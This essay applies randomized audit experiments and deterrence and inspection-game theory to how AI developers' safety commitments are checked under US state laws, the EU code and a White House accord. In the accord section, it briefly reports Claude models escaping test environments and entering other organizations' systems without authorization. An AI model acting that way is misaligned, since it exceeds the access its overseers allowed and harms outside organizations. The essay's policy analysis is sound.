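# What randomized audit research implies for enforcing AI safety commitments

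## What have AI developers promised, and who checks it?

Economists have tested audits by randomly choosing which villages, factories, taxpayers or workplaces would face more audits, or a different kind of auditor, and measuring what changed. Their results are relevant to checking AI companies' promises. The companies that train the most capable models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities, to add safeguards or hold a model back if the tests find any, and to report the results honestly. Outsiders can rely on these promises only as far as somebody checks them, and for now the companies do most of the checking themselves.

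These companies are usually called frontier developers. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the term mostly refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. State laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They impose heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

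A safety commitment is a developer's public promise, voluntary or backed by law, about testing, safeguards or reporting. Many of these promises appear in a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The three capabilities listed most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

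Most of the tests are self-reported evaluations. The developer runs them on its own model and publishes the results, usually in a report released with the model. A common biology test is the uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a task. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and also tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate.

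### One promise, and the evidence for it

In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the area) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the passage in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

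Suppose OpenAI releases a model and an outsider wants to know whether the company kept this promise. She would want the dated results of the biology tests and proof that the company ran them on the released model rather than an earlier, weaker version. She would also want to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, since a model can score low when they make little effort. If the model did reach High, she would also need the results of the safeguard tests and a record, dated before the release, of the decision that the remaining risk was small enough. Without OpenAI's help, she can get only the release date and whatever OpenAI put in its report.

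Another difficulty would remain even with full access, because "sufficiently minimized" is a judgement. An auditor with every document could establish that someone at OpenAI made the judgement, when they made it, and on what evidence, but two honest auditors could still disagree about whether it was right.

Other commitments are much easier to check. Anyone with a browser can find out whether a developer has published a framework at all.

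### Seoul and the company frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks as their core commitment. Four more have joined since. Some developers already had frameworks, the first dating from September 2023. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, compared with twenty signatories. The Seoul commitments did not assign an inspector to check compliance, and groups like METR keep count on their own initiative.

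All twelve documents describe safeguards for deployment, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, which is a serious gap because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. These counts cover only written commitments and don't show whether the companies kept them.

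All twelve frameworks address accountability, but METR defines that element as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. In practice, a developer's own staff and board do the checking, along with any outsiders the developer invites. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. All twelve frameworks also let the developer make updates, and Anthropic has rewritten its own since METR's comparison, so an auditor first has to establish which version applied on the day in question.

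### The state laws

California was the first state to require these documents by law. Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The legislature explained in the preamble that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

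*California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights and the use of third parties to assess risk. The developer largely decides what to write about each. For example, it must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but the act does not require it to commission any.

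Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third parties took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025), so the state can enforce commitments the company wrote itself.

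The law is weaker on checking what developers disclose than on requiring disclosure. The attorney general can sue. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery and send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their own models, by default every three months. These reports are exempt from the public records act. The public gets the framework and the transparency report, minus any redactions. Nearly all of this material comes from the developer. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the design as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. They support the approach but write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

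An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement, among other cuts, to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

New York also removed third-party audits from the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The remaining duties, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follow California's. Unlike California's law, New York's gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office inside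 the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and carry out the act. The attorney general may sue, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

An Illinois law signed in early July 2026 requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins writes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that this duty has "no analog in California or New York law". The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

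Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may require the auditor to review them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

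The audit covers both the duty to follow the framework and the ban on false statements, so it examines whether the developer kept its promises and whether it described its tests truthfully. It is less clear how thorough the audit will be, because the act does not require the auditor to repeat any of the developer's tests, and "materials" could mean only documents or could include the model itself.

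### The European code

In the European Union, the AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to meet them. The European Commission issued the final code in July 2025. It has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. A developer that signs must, among other things, define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Developers may decline the code and show compliance with the act some other way.

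The AI Office, part of the Commission, checks compliance. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the power to enforce them began only a year later, four months ago. The Commission's powers include requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts in 2027. Of all the arrangements now in force, this one comes closest to a top-down audit, in which an authority has the right to see records and inspect.

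### The White House accord

The newest commitments are in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House has since listed SpaceX in xAI's place. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

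The accord followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

Mascellino describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee oversees all this and receives the reports.

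The September text had no dates. The White House published deadlines after the companies met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The board committee deadline has the softest wording, since each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

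The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The external audit is narrower than in Illinois. It covers whether the controls work, but not whether the developer followed its published framework or described its test results accurately. The report goes to a committee of the company's own board.

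An executive order from June 2026 is also voluntary. It asks developers to give the government early access to their models for review. The administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before signing, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Bills before Congress would go further, but none has passed.

The position in early December 2026 is therefore as follows.

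| Commitment | Status | Who checks now |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | No appointed checker; outside groups count what companies publish |
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary, except where a law requires compliance | The developer's own staff and board, and outsiders it invites |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Emergency services office reads reports; attorney general can sue; no required audit |
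| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nobody yet; then a state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois act | In force from January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Nobody yet; then a third-party auditor and the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code optional; act enforceable since August 2026 for newer models | The AI Office, which can seek information and access to models |
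| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | The company's internal team and board committee, and an external auditor it must hire by 31 December |

### What a randomized experiment can show

Within a few years, some developers will have been audited and others won't. Comparing the two groups could be badly misleading, because any gap between them would combine the effect of the audits with differences that existed beforehand. Suppose ten careful developers each break one commitment a year, ten careless ones each break five, and only the careful ones volunteer for audits. Even if the audits change nothing, they will appear to prevent four out of every five violations. If a regulator instead audits the firms it suspects, the audited firms will look worse than the rest even where audits help.

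A randomized field experiment separates them. "Field" means that it involves real firms or officials and real money. The researchers decide by lottery who gets the audits (the treatment group) and who carries on as before (the control group). Because the lottery doesn't depend on who is careful, each group gets the same mix on average, and both would have averaged about three violations without audits. If the treatment group then averages two, the audits probably prevented the third. The groups can still differ by chance, so researchers want large groups and report how big a gap chance alone could produce.

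No one has published an experiment of this kind on frontier developers, and the small number of companies would make one difficult. If the accord's six signatories were split at random into two groups of three, the three most careful would end up in the same group one time in ten. The existing experiments drew from hundreds or thousands of villages, firms or taxpayers, and applying their results to a handful of AI companies requires inference.

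## Why would the chance of an audit change behaviour?

Economists developed a theory of audits long before anyone tested it by assigning audits at random. It assumes that people and companies break a rule when they expect to gain from doing so, even after allowing for the chance of punishment. In the mathematical model in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than he could get by using his time and money elsewhere.

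In Becker's model, deterrence depends on the chance that an offence ends in conviction and on the size of the punishment. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters exactly as much as a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Police and courts cost money, but a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives what the offender pays. The cheapest policy for such offenders is therefore to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. One obstacle, which Becker noted, is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

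Allingham and Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, unreported income is like a risky investment that pays off if the tax office misses it and loses money if the office finds it. Sandmo later pointed out in *An Evasive Topic* that the model treats discovery as equivalent to conviction, although a court may not uphold the tax office's assessment. The difference could be large for AI developers, so it helps to break Becker's p into its parts.

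### The deterrence condition

Let q be the audit probability, d the detection rate, s the chance that a finding leads to a penalty, and F the size of that penalty. Let g be what the firm gains from the violation, which it keeps even if it has to pay. A calculating firm that is indifferent to risk complies when

q × d × s × F > g.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a round of biology tests before each release. Skipping them would let the developer release a few weeks early and earn an extra $10 million. An authority audits one release in 25, its auditors notice a skipped test half the time, and half of their findings lead to a penalty. The developer then has a 1% chance of being penalized, so the penalty must exceed $1 billion, or 100 times the gain, for skipping the tests to lose money on average.

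| Audit probability q | Detection rate d | Chance of a penalty s | Overall chance of paying | Penalty needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | over $1 billion |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | over $40 million |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | over $12.3 million |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | over $10 million |

Auditing every release cuts the necessary penalty by a factor of 25, but the penalty still has to be four times the gain. To lower it further, the authority needs auditors who miss fewer violations or prosecutors who act more often.

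If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, even a developer that is certain to pay, as in the table's last row, comes out $9 million ahead. More auditing therefore won't change the decision unless a finding also hurts the developer in some other way. An order to withdraw the model could do that by taking away the gain, but it would not be enough without a fine. Even if the order took away the whole $10 million, a developer with any chance of escaping it would still do better on average by violating.

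The four parts also show where current arrangements could fail. Illinois's annual audits will make q equal to 1, but d could be low if auditors see only documents. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board, so s is largely the company's choice and F is whatever embarrassment or lost business follows. California requires no audits, so q there is roughly the chance that the attorney general decides to investigate.

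### When the inspector also chooses

So far q has been a fixed number, but inspectors have budgets and will look less often when they expect to find nothing. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. The political scientist George Tsebelis used it to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed risk like the weather.

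*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard inspection game. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violation is worth r to her, with r larger than k. For now, an inspection always catches a violation and a penalty always follows. The penalty F is larger than the violator's gain g.

| | Inspector looks | Inspector doesn't look |
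|---|---|---|
| **Firm violates** | Firm gets g − F; inspector gets r − k | Firm gets g; inspector gets 0 |
| **Firm complies** | Firm gets 0; inspector gets −k | Firm gets 0; inspector gets 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the firm complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting. The firm then gains by violating, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect, which in turn gives the firm a reason to comply. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize their choices, each with a probability that leaves the other no reason to change.

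If the firm violates with probability v, the inspector earns vr − k on average by inspecting, where r is her reward for finding a violation and k is the cost of inspecting. She earns nothing if she doesn't inspect, so she is indifferent when v = k/r. If she inspects with probability q, the firm earns g − qF on average by violating, where g is its gain from the violation and F is the penalty if it is caught. It earns nothing by complying, so it is indifferent when q = g/F.

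The penalty affects only the inspection rate. Suppose a firm gains $1 million from a violation and pays a $4 million penalty if caught, while the inspector pays $100,000 for each inspection and earns $500,000 for catching a violation. The inspector looks 25% of the time and the firm violates 20% of the time. If the legislature doubles the penalty to $8 million, the inspector responds by looking only 12.5% of the time, and the firm still violates 20% of the time.

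Better tools and access for auditors would reduce violations in this game by raising the detection rate, even though bigger fines would not reduce them. Suppose inspections catch only half of violations and the penalty stays at the original $4 million. The inspection rate then rises to 50%, and the violation rate doubles to 40% because the inspector gains less from each visit.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a model where an auditor inspects an AI system in training. Heavier punishment for bad answers lowers the audit rate, and the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's gains and losses. The more the auditor loses by wrongly flagging a good answer, the more bad answers there are in equilibrium. An auditor that fears a lawsuit from a developer it wrongly accuses would have a similar reason to inspect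 less.

### When larger penalties work after all

The paradox depends on what the inspector wants. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models an inspector who collects the fine herself, so a larger fine gives her more reason to inspect, and the violation rate falls.

It also disappears if she can commit to an inspection rate in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) builds on Michael Maschler's 1966 work and imagines an inspector who decides whether to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds outsiders can verify. In the example above, she could announce a rate of 26%. Violating would then gain the firm $1 million but carry an expected penalty of $1.04 million, so it would always comply. With an $8 million penalty, a rate of 13% would be enough. Larger penalties are useful again because they allow her to enforce compliance with fewer inspections.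 Becker also had this setting in mind, since he treated the probability of conviction as something the state sets.

The commitment is hard to keep. An inspector who has deterred everyone finds nothing year after year, and each visit costs her $100,000. She, or whoever sets her budget, will be tempted to stop. A statute can help by fixing the audit rate, as Illinois has done by requiring an annual audit. But it is much harder to specify how thorough the auditor must be, so the same game can recur within each audit. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this for a narrower problem, checking whether AI companies have removed people's data from their models. In that paper, the auditor chooses how intensively to test, and more intensive tests detect more but cost more.

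In von Stengel's model, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the firm can count them. The firm complies while visits remain, then violates at every opportunity once they run out. A regulator that can make only three inspections a year shouldn't let developers learn before the year ends that it has made all three.

Ishikawa and Fontanari took another approach, simulating inspectors and citizens who copy more successful peers until one behaviour takes over in each group. High penalties usually eliminated crime. Oddly, penalties barely above the gain from crime usually did too, and moderate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were very scarce compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. These results are hard to apply to frontier developers, because there are only about half a dozen of them, and they have legal departments and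 don't learn by copying random peers.

### Paying the auditors

In the inspection game, the inspector gets a reward for each catch, but the model leaves out who pays it and whether she could earn more by keeping quiet. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied deterrence to the enforcers themselves. Suppose an inspector has a one in ten chance of losing her job if she takes a $50,000 bribe. She will refuse it if the job is worth over $500,000 more to her than her next best one. High pay can therefore keep inspectors honest, provided somebody also monitors them.

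Becker and Stigler also advocated private law enforcement. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that there are fewer areas where it is clearly more efficient than public enforcement than Becker and Stigler believed. One problem is that private enforcers who earn their income by catching violators can lose money if they deter too many violations, an argument that *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* traces to a 1980 paper by Polinsky.

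*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) describes the same problem in a theoretical model of AI auditing, with payoffs the researchers chose and no data from real audits. Fifty AI companies race to bring new capabilities to market, and the unsafe ones move faster but risk a disaster. Each company must use one of fifty private auditors. A good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies but loses 1 unit because its tools and staff are expensive. A poor auditor catches none and breaks even. The government can't tell the two kinds apart, but the companies can, and each sees which kind it has before deciding how to behave.

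If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, the scheme fails. Companies facing a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor earns no bounty and loses what it spent on quality. Over time, auditors stop investing in quality and companies keep behaving unsafely. Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good auditor that deters violations ends up 0.2 ahead after its costs. A poor auditor misses the violations of the unsafe companies it faces, so it has to return the payment and ends up with nothing.

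This works only if the government can find out what the auditors missed. In the model it does so by monitoring AI incidents. But a developer could skip a promised test without causing an incident, and an auditor that missed this would keep its payment. For commitments about testing and reporting, the government would need another check, such as repeating a sample of the auditor's work.

The sanction in this model is a slowdown, which Bova et al. find must be harsher when detection rates are lower. They doubt that governments could shut a powerful company out of its market, so there is a limit to how far harsher sanctions can make up for weak audits. They also report that paying auditors has less benefit when the market has around 10 AI companies instead of 50. This is a serious limitation here, since only six companies signed the White House accord.

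The auditor doesn't fully control the detection rate either. In another theoretical model, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), the company selling an AI system chooses how auditable to make it, and regulators can impose penalties only when there is usable evidence. A developer facing a large fine could respond by keeping its promises or by keeping worse records. Rules about what developers must log and preserve would make it harder to keep worse records.

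Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study whom to punish in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Their model is also a race, but developers may first pledge to act safely, and only those who pledge and then cheat face a sanction. The pledge binds only if both competitors make it. Where safety is better for society but developers gain more from being reckless, this produces more safety than punishment without pledges. It also leaves developers free to take risks where society gains from them. This is encouraging for a system built on voluntary frameworks. However, the model assumes that players learn of a broken pledge without any audit, and detecting broken pledges is the hardest part of the problem for AI.

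### What the calculation leaves out

Taken literally, the theory predicts far too much cheating. Sandmo gives an example in which the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, so evasion pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Realistic audit rates are well below 10%, so the model implies that nearly everyone should be evading tax, which its critics regard as implausible.

Behaviour depends partly on the audit probability people perceive, and Sandmo cites evidence that taxpayers may greatly overestimate it. AI developers have almost no enforcement history to judge from, so their guesses could be badly wrong in either direction. A regulator might get more compliance in its first year than its budget would suggest, and less after several years without visible enforcement. Behaviour also depends on third-party reporting. In most Western countries, employers report wages directly to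 the tax office, so hiding wages is pointless whatever the audit rate.

Damage to a firm's reputation adds to the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) in effect includes this by adding a loss L to the fine F, so that a firm complies when its cost of compliance is below the detection probability times (F + L). It concludes that detection matters more than the fine, because a 10% rise in the detection probability raises the expected penalty by 10%, while a 10% rise in the fine raises it by less, since L doesn't change. For a developer that sells to banks and governments, L could be far larger than any fine, or close to zero if customers don't care about the broken commitment.

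A company's decisions also involve several people, who may not share the same gains and penalties. A manager who skips a test may collect a bonus for the early release while shareholders pay the fine. However, a developer that misreports a test usually needs several employees to keep quiet, whereas a taxpayer can hide income alone. Any of those employees might object, resign or talk to a journalist.

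In Sandmo's account, a bad conscience hurts whether or not anyone finds out, unlike stigma, which hurts only those whom the authorities discover. Staff opposition can work like a bad conscience. If skipping a test would cost a developer $1 million in resignations and internal conflict, it would bear that cost with or without an audit. A fine with a 1% chance of being imposed would have to be $100 million to have the same expected cost.

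## Do audits from above work better than monitoring by the community?

Under the deterrence condition, more frequent audits achieve little if auditors take bribes or nobody acts on their findings. Many development specialists therefore put more hope in monitoring by the people who use a public service, because they lose when officials steal from it. The World Bank devoted its 2004 World Development Report to this idea.

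Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested both approaches in one experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. Knowing that an audit was certain cut missing money by about eight percentage points. Bringing more villagers into the monitoring made little difference on average, although it reduced one kind of theft, and it also worked when the organizers kept village officials out of the process.

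### The road grants

The money came from the Kecamatan (subdistrict) Development Project, which the Indonesian government financed with a World Bank loan. The study took place in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. A typical village in the study received about $8,800, more than the average village government spent in a year. Villagers used it to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel so that it stayed passable in the rainy season. An elected team of villagers, rather than a contractor, bought the materials and hired the workers.

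The team could steal by agreeing with a supplier to bill for more rock than the trucks delivered. Javanese villagers often work unpaid on public works, so the team could also bill for wages it never paid.

The program already had some safeguards. The team received its money in three instalments, and to get the second and third it had to explain its spending at an open village meeting. Usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most belonged to the village elite. The government's development audit agency, BPKP, also inspected about 4% of projects. J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, reports in its summary *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* that people often considered this agency corrupt too.

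### Two separate lotteries

Olken used one lottery to raise the audit probability from 4% to 100% in 283 villages, while it stayed at 4% in the other 325. The lottery selected whole subdistricts rather than single villages, because officials who saw auditors in a neighboring village might have expected an audit too.

The other lottery assigned villages individually. About a third received invitations to the accountability meetings, about a third received invitations with anonymous comment forms, and the rest received neither. Because the two lotteries were independent, every combination of their results occurred, with 93 to 114 villages in each.

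Project staff announced the audits at the meeting where villagers planned construction. The design and budget were already fixed, so a team could not respond by choosing a different road or asking for more money. BPKP sent a letter about two months later. During construction, auditors visited one randomly chosen village in each audited subdistrict to show that the threat was real, and after construction they visited every village in those subdistricts. They read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. A dishonest official therefore risked public shame and the loss of future grants for his village. Prosecution was possible in theory but rare for village officials.

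Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without a formal invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. So the project sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting, enough for roughly half of all households. In each village, a lottery also decided whether schoolchildren took the invitations home or the heads of neighbourhoods and hamlets handed them out.

Villagers used the comment forms to give their opinions of the project's prices, finances and construction. They put the unsigned forms in a sealed box, and a member of the research staff read a summary at the meeting.

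### How engineers measured the missing money

Each village had to account for every rupiah of its grant, so stolen money had to show up as a gap between its road's reported cost and its actual cost. Estimating the actual cost took three surveys.

Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel in them. Multiplying by the road's length and width gave the total quantities. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material from people outside the village, without mentioning the road program until the end of the interview, and Olken used the median. Workers told the surveyors which tasks were paid and at what wage.

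Some material disappears without any theft, for example when sand blows off a truck. To find out how much, the researchers built four test roads, each 60 metres long, and measured all the material before it left the trucks. Between a week and a year later, engineers examined these roads with the same methods they used in the villages. The test roads contained 1.75 times as much gravel as the engineers could find, probably because some slipped between the rocks and the engineers counted it as sand. Olken corrected the estimates for every village accordingly.

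The measure of missing spending is

ln(reported spending) − ln(estimated actual spending).

If a village reports $8,000 for a road that cost $6,400, the result is 0.22, or about 22% missing. The average across the villages was about 24%, but that figure depends heavily on the test roads. The difference between audited and unaudited villages is more reliable, because the same correction applies to both.

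Nobody told the villagers about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived, so the teams could not prepare for it. The engineers also finished before the final audits began.

### What certain audits changed

Missing spending on the main road was 27.7% in villages that kept the 4% audit probability and 19.2% in villages that were sure they would be audited. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is a reduction of about 30% in missing spending.

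The p-value for the effect of audits, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if audits had no effect, was 0.058. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, and whether this result meets that threshold depends on which villages are compared and how much of the construction is counted.

| Comparison | Main road only | Road plus culverts, retaining walls and similar works |
|---|---|---|
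| Audited villages against all others | −8.5 points (p = 0.058) | −9.1 points (p = 0.034) |
| Adjusted for which engineering team measured the road | −7.6 points (p = 0.039) | −8.6 points (p = 0.022) |
| Only within the groups of similar subdistricts used for the lottery | −4.8 points (p = 0.123) | −9.0 points (p = 0.008) |

The smallest estimate is low partly because, in 13 of the 50 lottery groups, the usable villages were either all audited or all unaudited, so a comparison within groups leaves them out. The broader measure loses fewer villages this way and shows a clear effect. Olken settles on a reduction of about eight points. It is fairly safe to conclude that the audits reduced theft, but the true effect could be closer to five points.

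The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their only visit when the engineers came. The teams also appear to have built better roads rather than only improving their accounts, since real spending rose relative to the budgets fixed before the lottery while reported spending stayed about the same. However, this breakdown is not statistically significant.

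Favouritism in hiring increased in the audited villages. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction but not who got the jobs. About 30% of households had someone in paid work on the road. Audits made relatives of village officials 8 percentage points more likely to have such work, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely.

Officials may have been replacing stolen money with jobs for their families, or they may have wanted workers they could trust now that someone would inspect the result. Olken leans towards favouritism, because villagers with many other social ties gained no similar advantage and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he considers this evidence only suggestive.

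### Were the audits worth the money?

Each audit cost $335 in cash. Olken adds $134 for the economic harm of raising taxes to pay for it and $31 for the time villagers spent at extra meetings, for a total of $500. The $500 price quoted in some summaries is this total.

He weighs this against $1,213 in benefits, nearly all from a road that lasts longer. He assumes that every dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost use of the road. He also counts the $468 that officials no longer stole as a loss, because officials are members of society too. This leaves a net gain of $245 per village. A finance ministry would probably just compare the $468 in theft prevented with the $335 in audit fees, and the audits are worthwhile by that measure too.

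Audits might have been more cost-effective at a lower rate. Olken suggests that auditing 50% or even 25% of projects could achieve most of the gain, while the cost would fall roughly in proportion. At 25%, the cash cost would average about $84 per village. But he compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so his experiment can't show the effect of rates in between. Experiments that varied the audit probability, discussed later, are a better guide.

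### Why a fifth of the money was still missing

Teams that knew they would be audited still left 19.2% of their spending unexplained. Some of this may not be theft, since the test roads might have understated normal losses. But a large part probably is, and the auditors' reports help explain why.

The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, most of them procedural. Half the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger properly, 38% had broken the rules for choosing suppliers, and 28% lacked documents showing that materials had arrived. In one case, auditors could not verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt. A missing receipt is weak evidence for a prosecution, because it may mean that someone stole the money or that someone lost the receipt. The auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any.

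In terms of the deterrence condition, the experiment raised the audit probability q to 1 but did nothing to raise the chance that a finding leads to a penalty, which stayed low, at least for formal punishment.

Bribery is another possible explanation. Olken tested it by having his engineers fill in the same checklist as the auditors. The two sets of scores agreed reasonably well, so the auditors were not completely corrupt. Villages that the auditors scored one standard deviation higher on paperwork had 5.5 points less money missing, but the auditors' scores for the physical construction did not predict missing money. Apparently, inspecting a finished road reveals little about how much rock went into it.

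Officials also stole less when they had more to lose. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, estimated missing spending was only about 6%. Even if an audit doesn't lead to a conviction, voters who hear its findings can remove the politician from office.

The experiment covered a single round of grants. If the same auditors returned every year, officials would have more chances to build the relationships that make bribery easier. Olken suggests rotating auditors to prevent this.

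### Why more participation did so little

The invitations raised the number of ordinary villagers at the meetings, meaning people with no official position or informal leadership role, from 16 to 29. But missing spending fell by only about two or three percentage points with either kind of invitation, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

This is partly because the meetings rarely acted on corruption. Invitations made people somewhat more likely to raise a problem that involved corruption, but only 3% of meetings ended in a serious step such as replacing a supplier, demanding money back or requesting an outside audit. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points. Olken calculates that even if each extra step had completely ended theft in its village, average missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

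The invitations did greatly reduce missing wages. In villages that received invitations without comment forms, 18.0% of labour spending was missing, compared with 36.9% in villages that received neither. The estimated reduction is 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison, with p-values between 0.024 and 0.098. Missing spending on materials did not fall. Because materials made up 68% of spending on the road and unskilled labour only 20%, the reduction in missing wages barely changed the total.

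Olken explains the difference mainly by free-riding. A labourer who discovers that the team billed the program for his unpaid work can demand the money for himself. If he discovers that some of the rock is missing, he can gain at most a small share in a better road, and he has to confront powerful neighbours to get it. Everyone else would enjoy the better road without taking that risk, so each villager has a reason to let somebody else complain.

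This account also fits the finding that the invitations reduced missing wages by less where more workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. But villages that hire outsiders may differ in other ways, and Olken calls the finding speculative.

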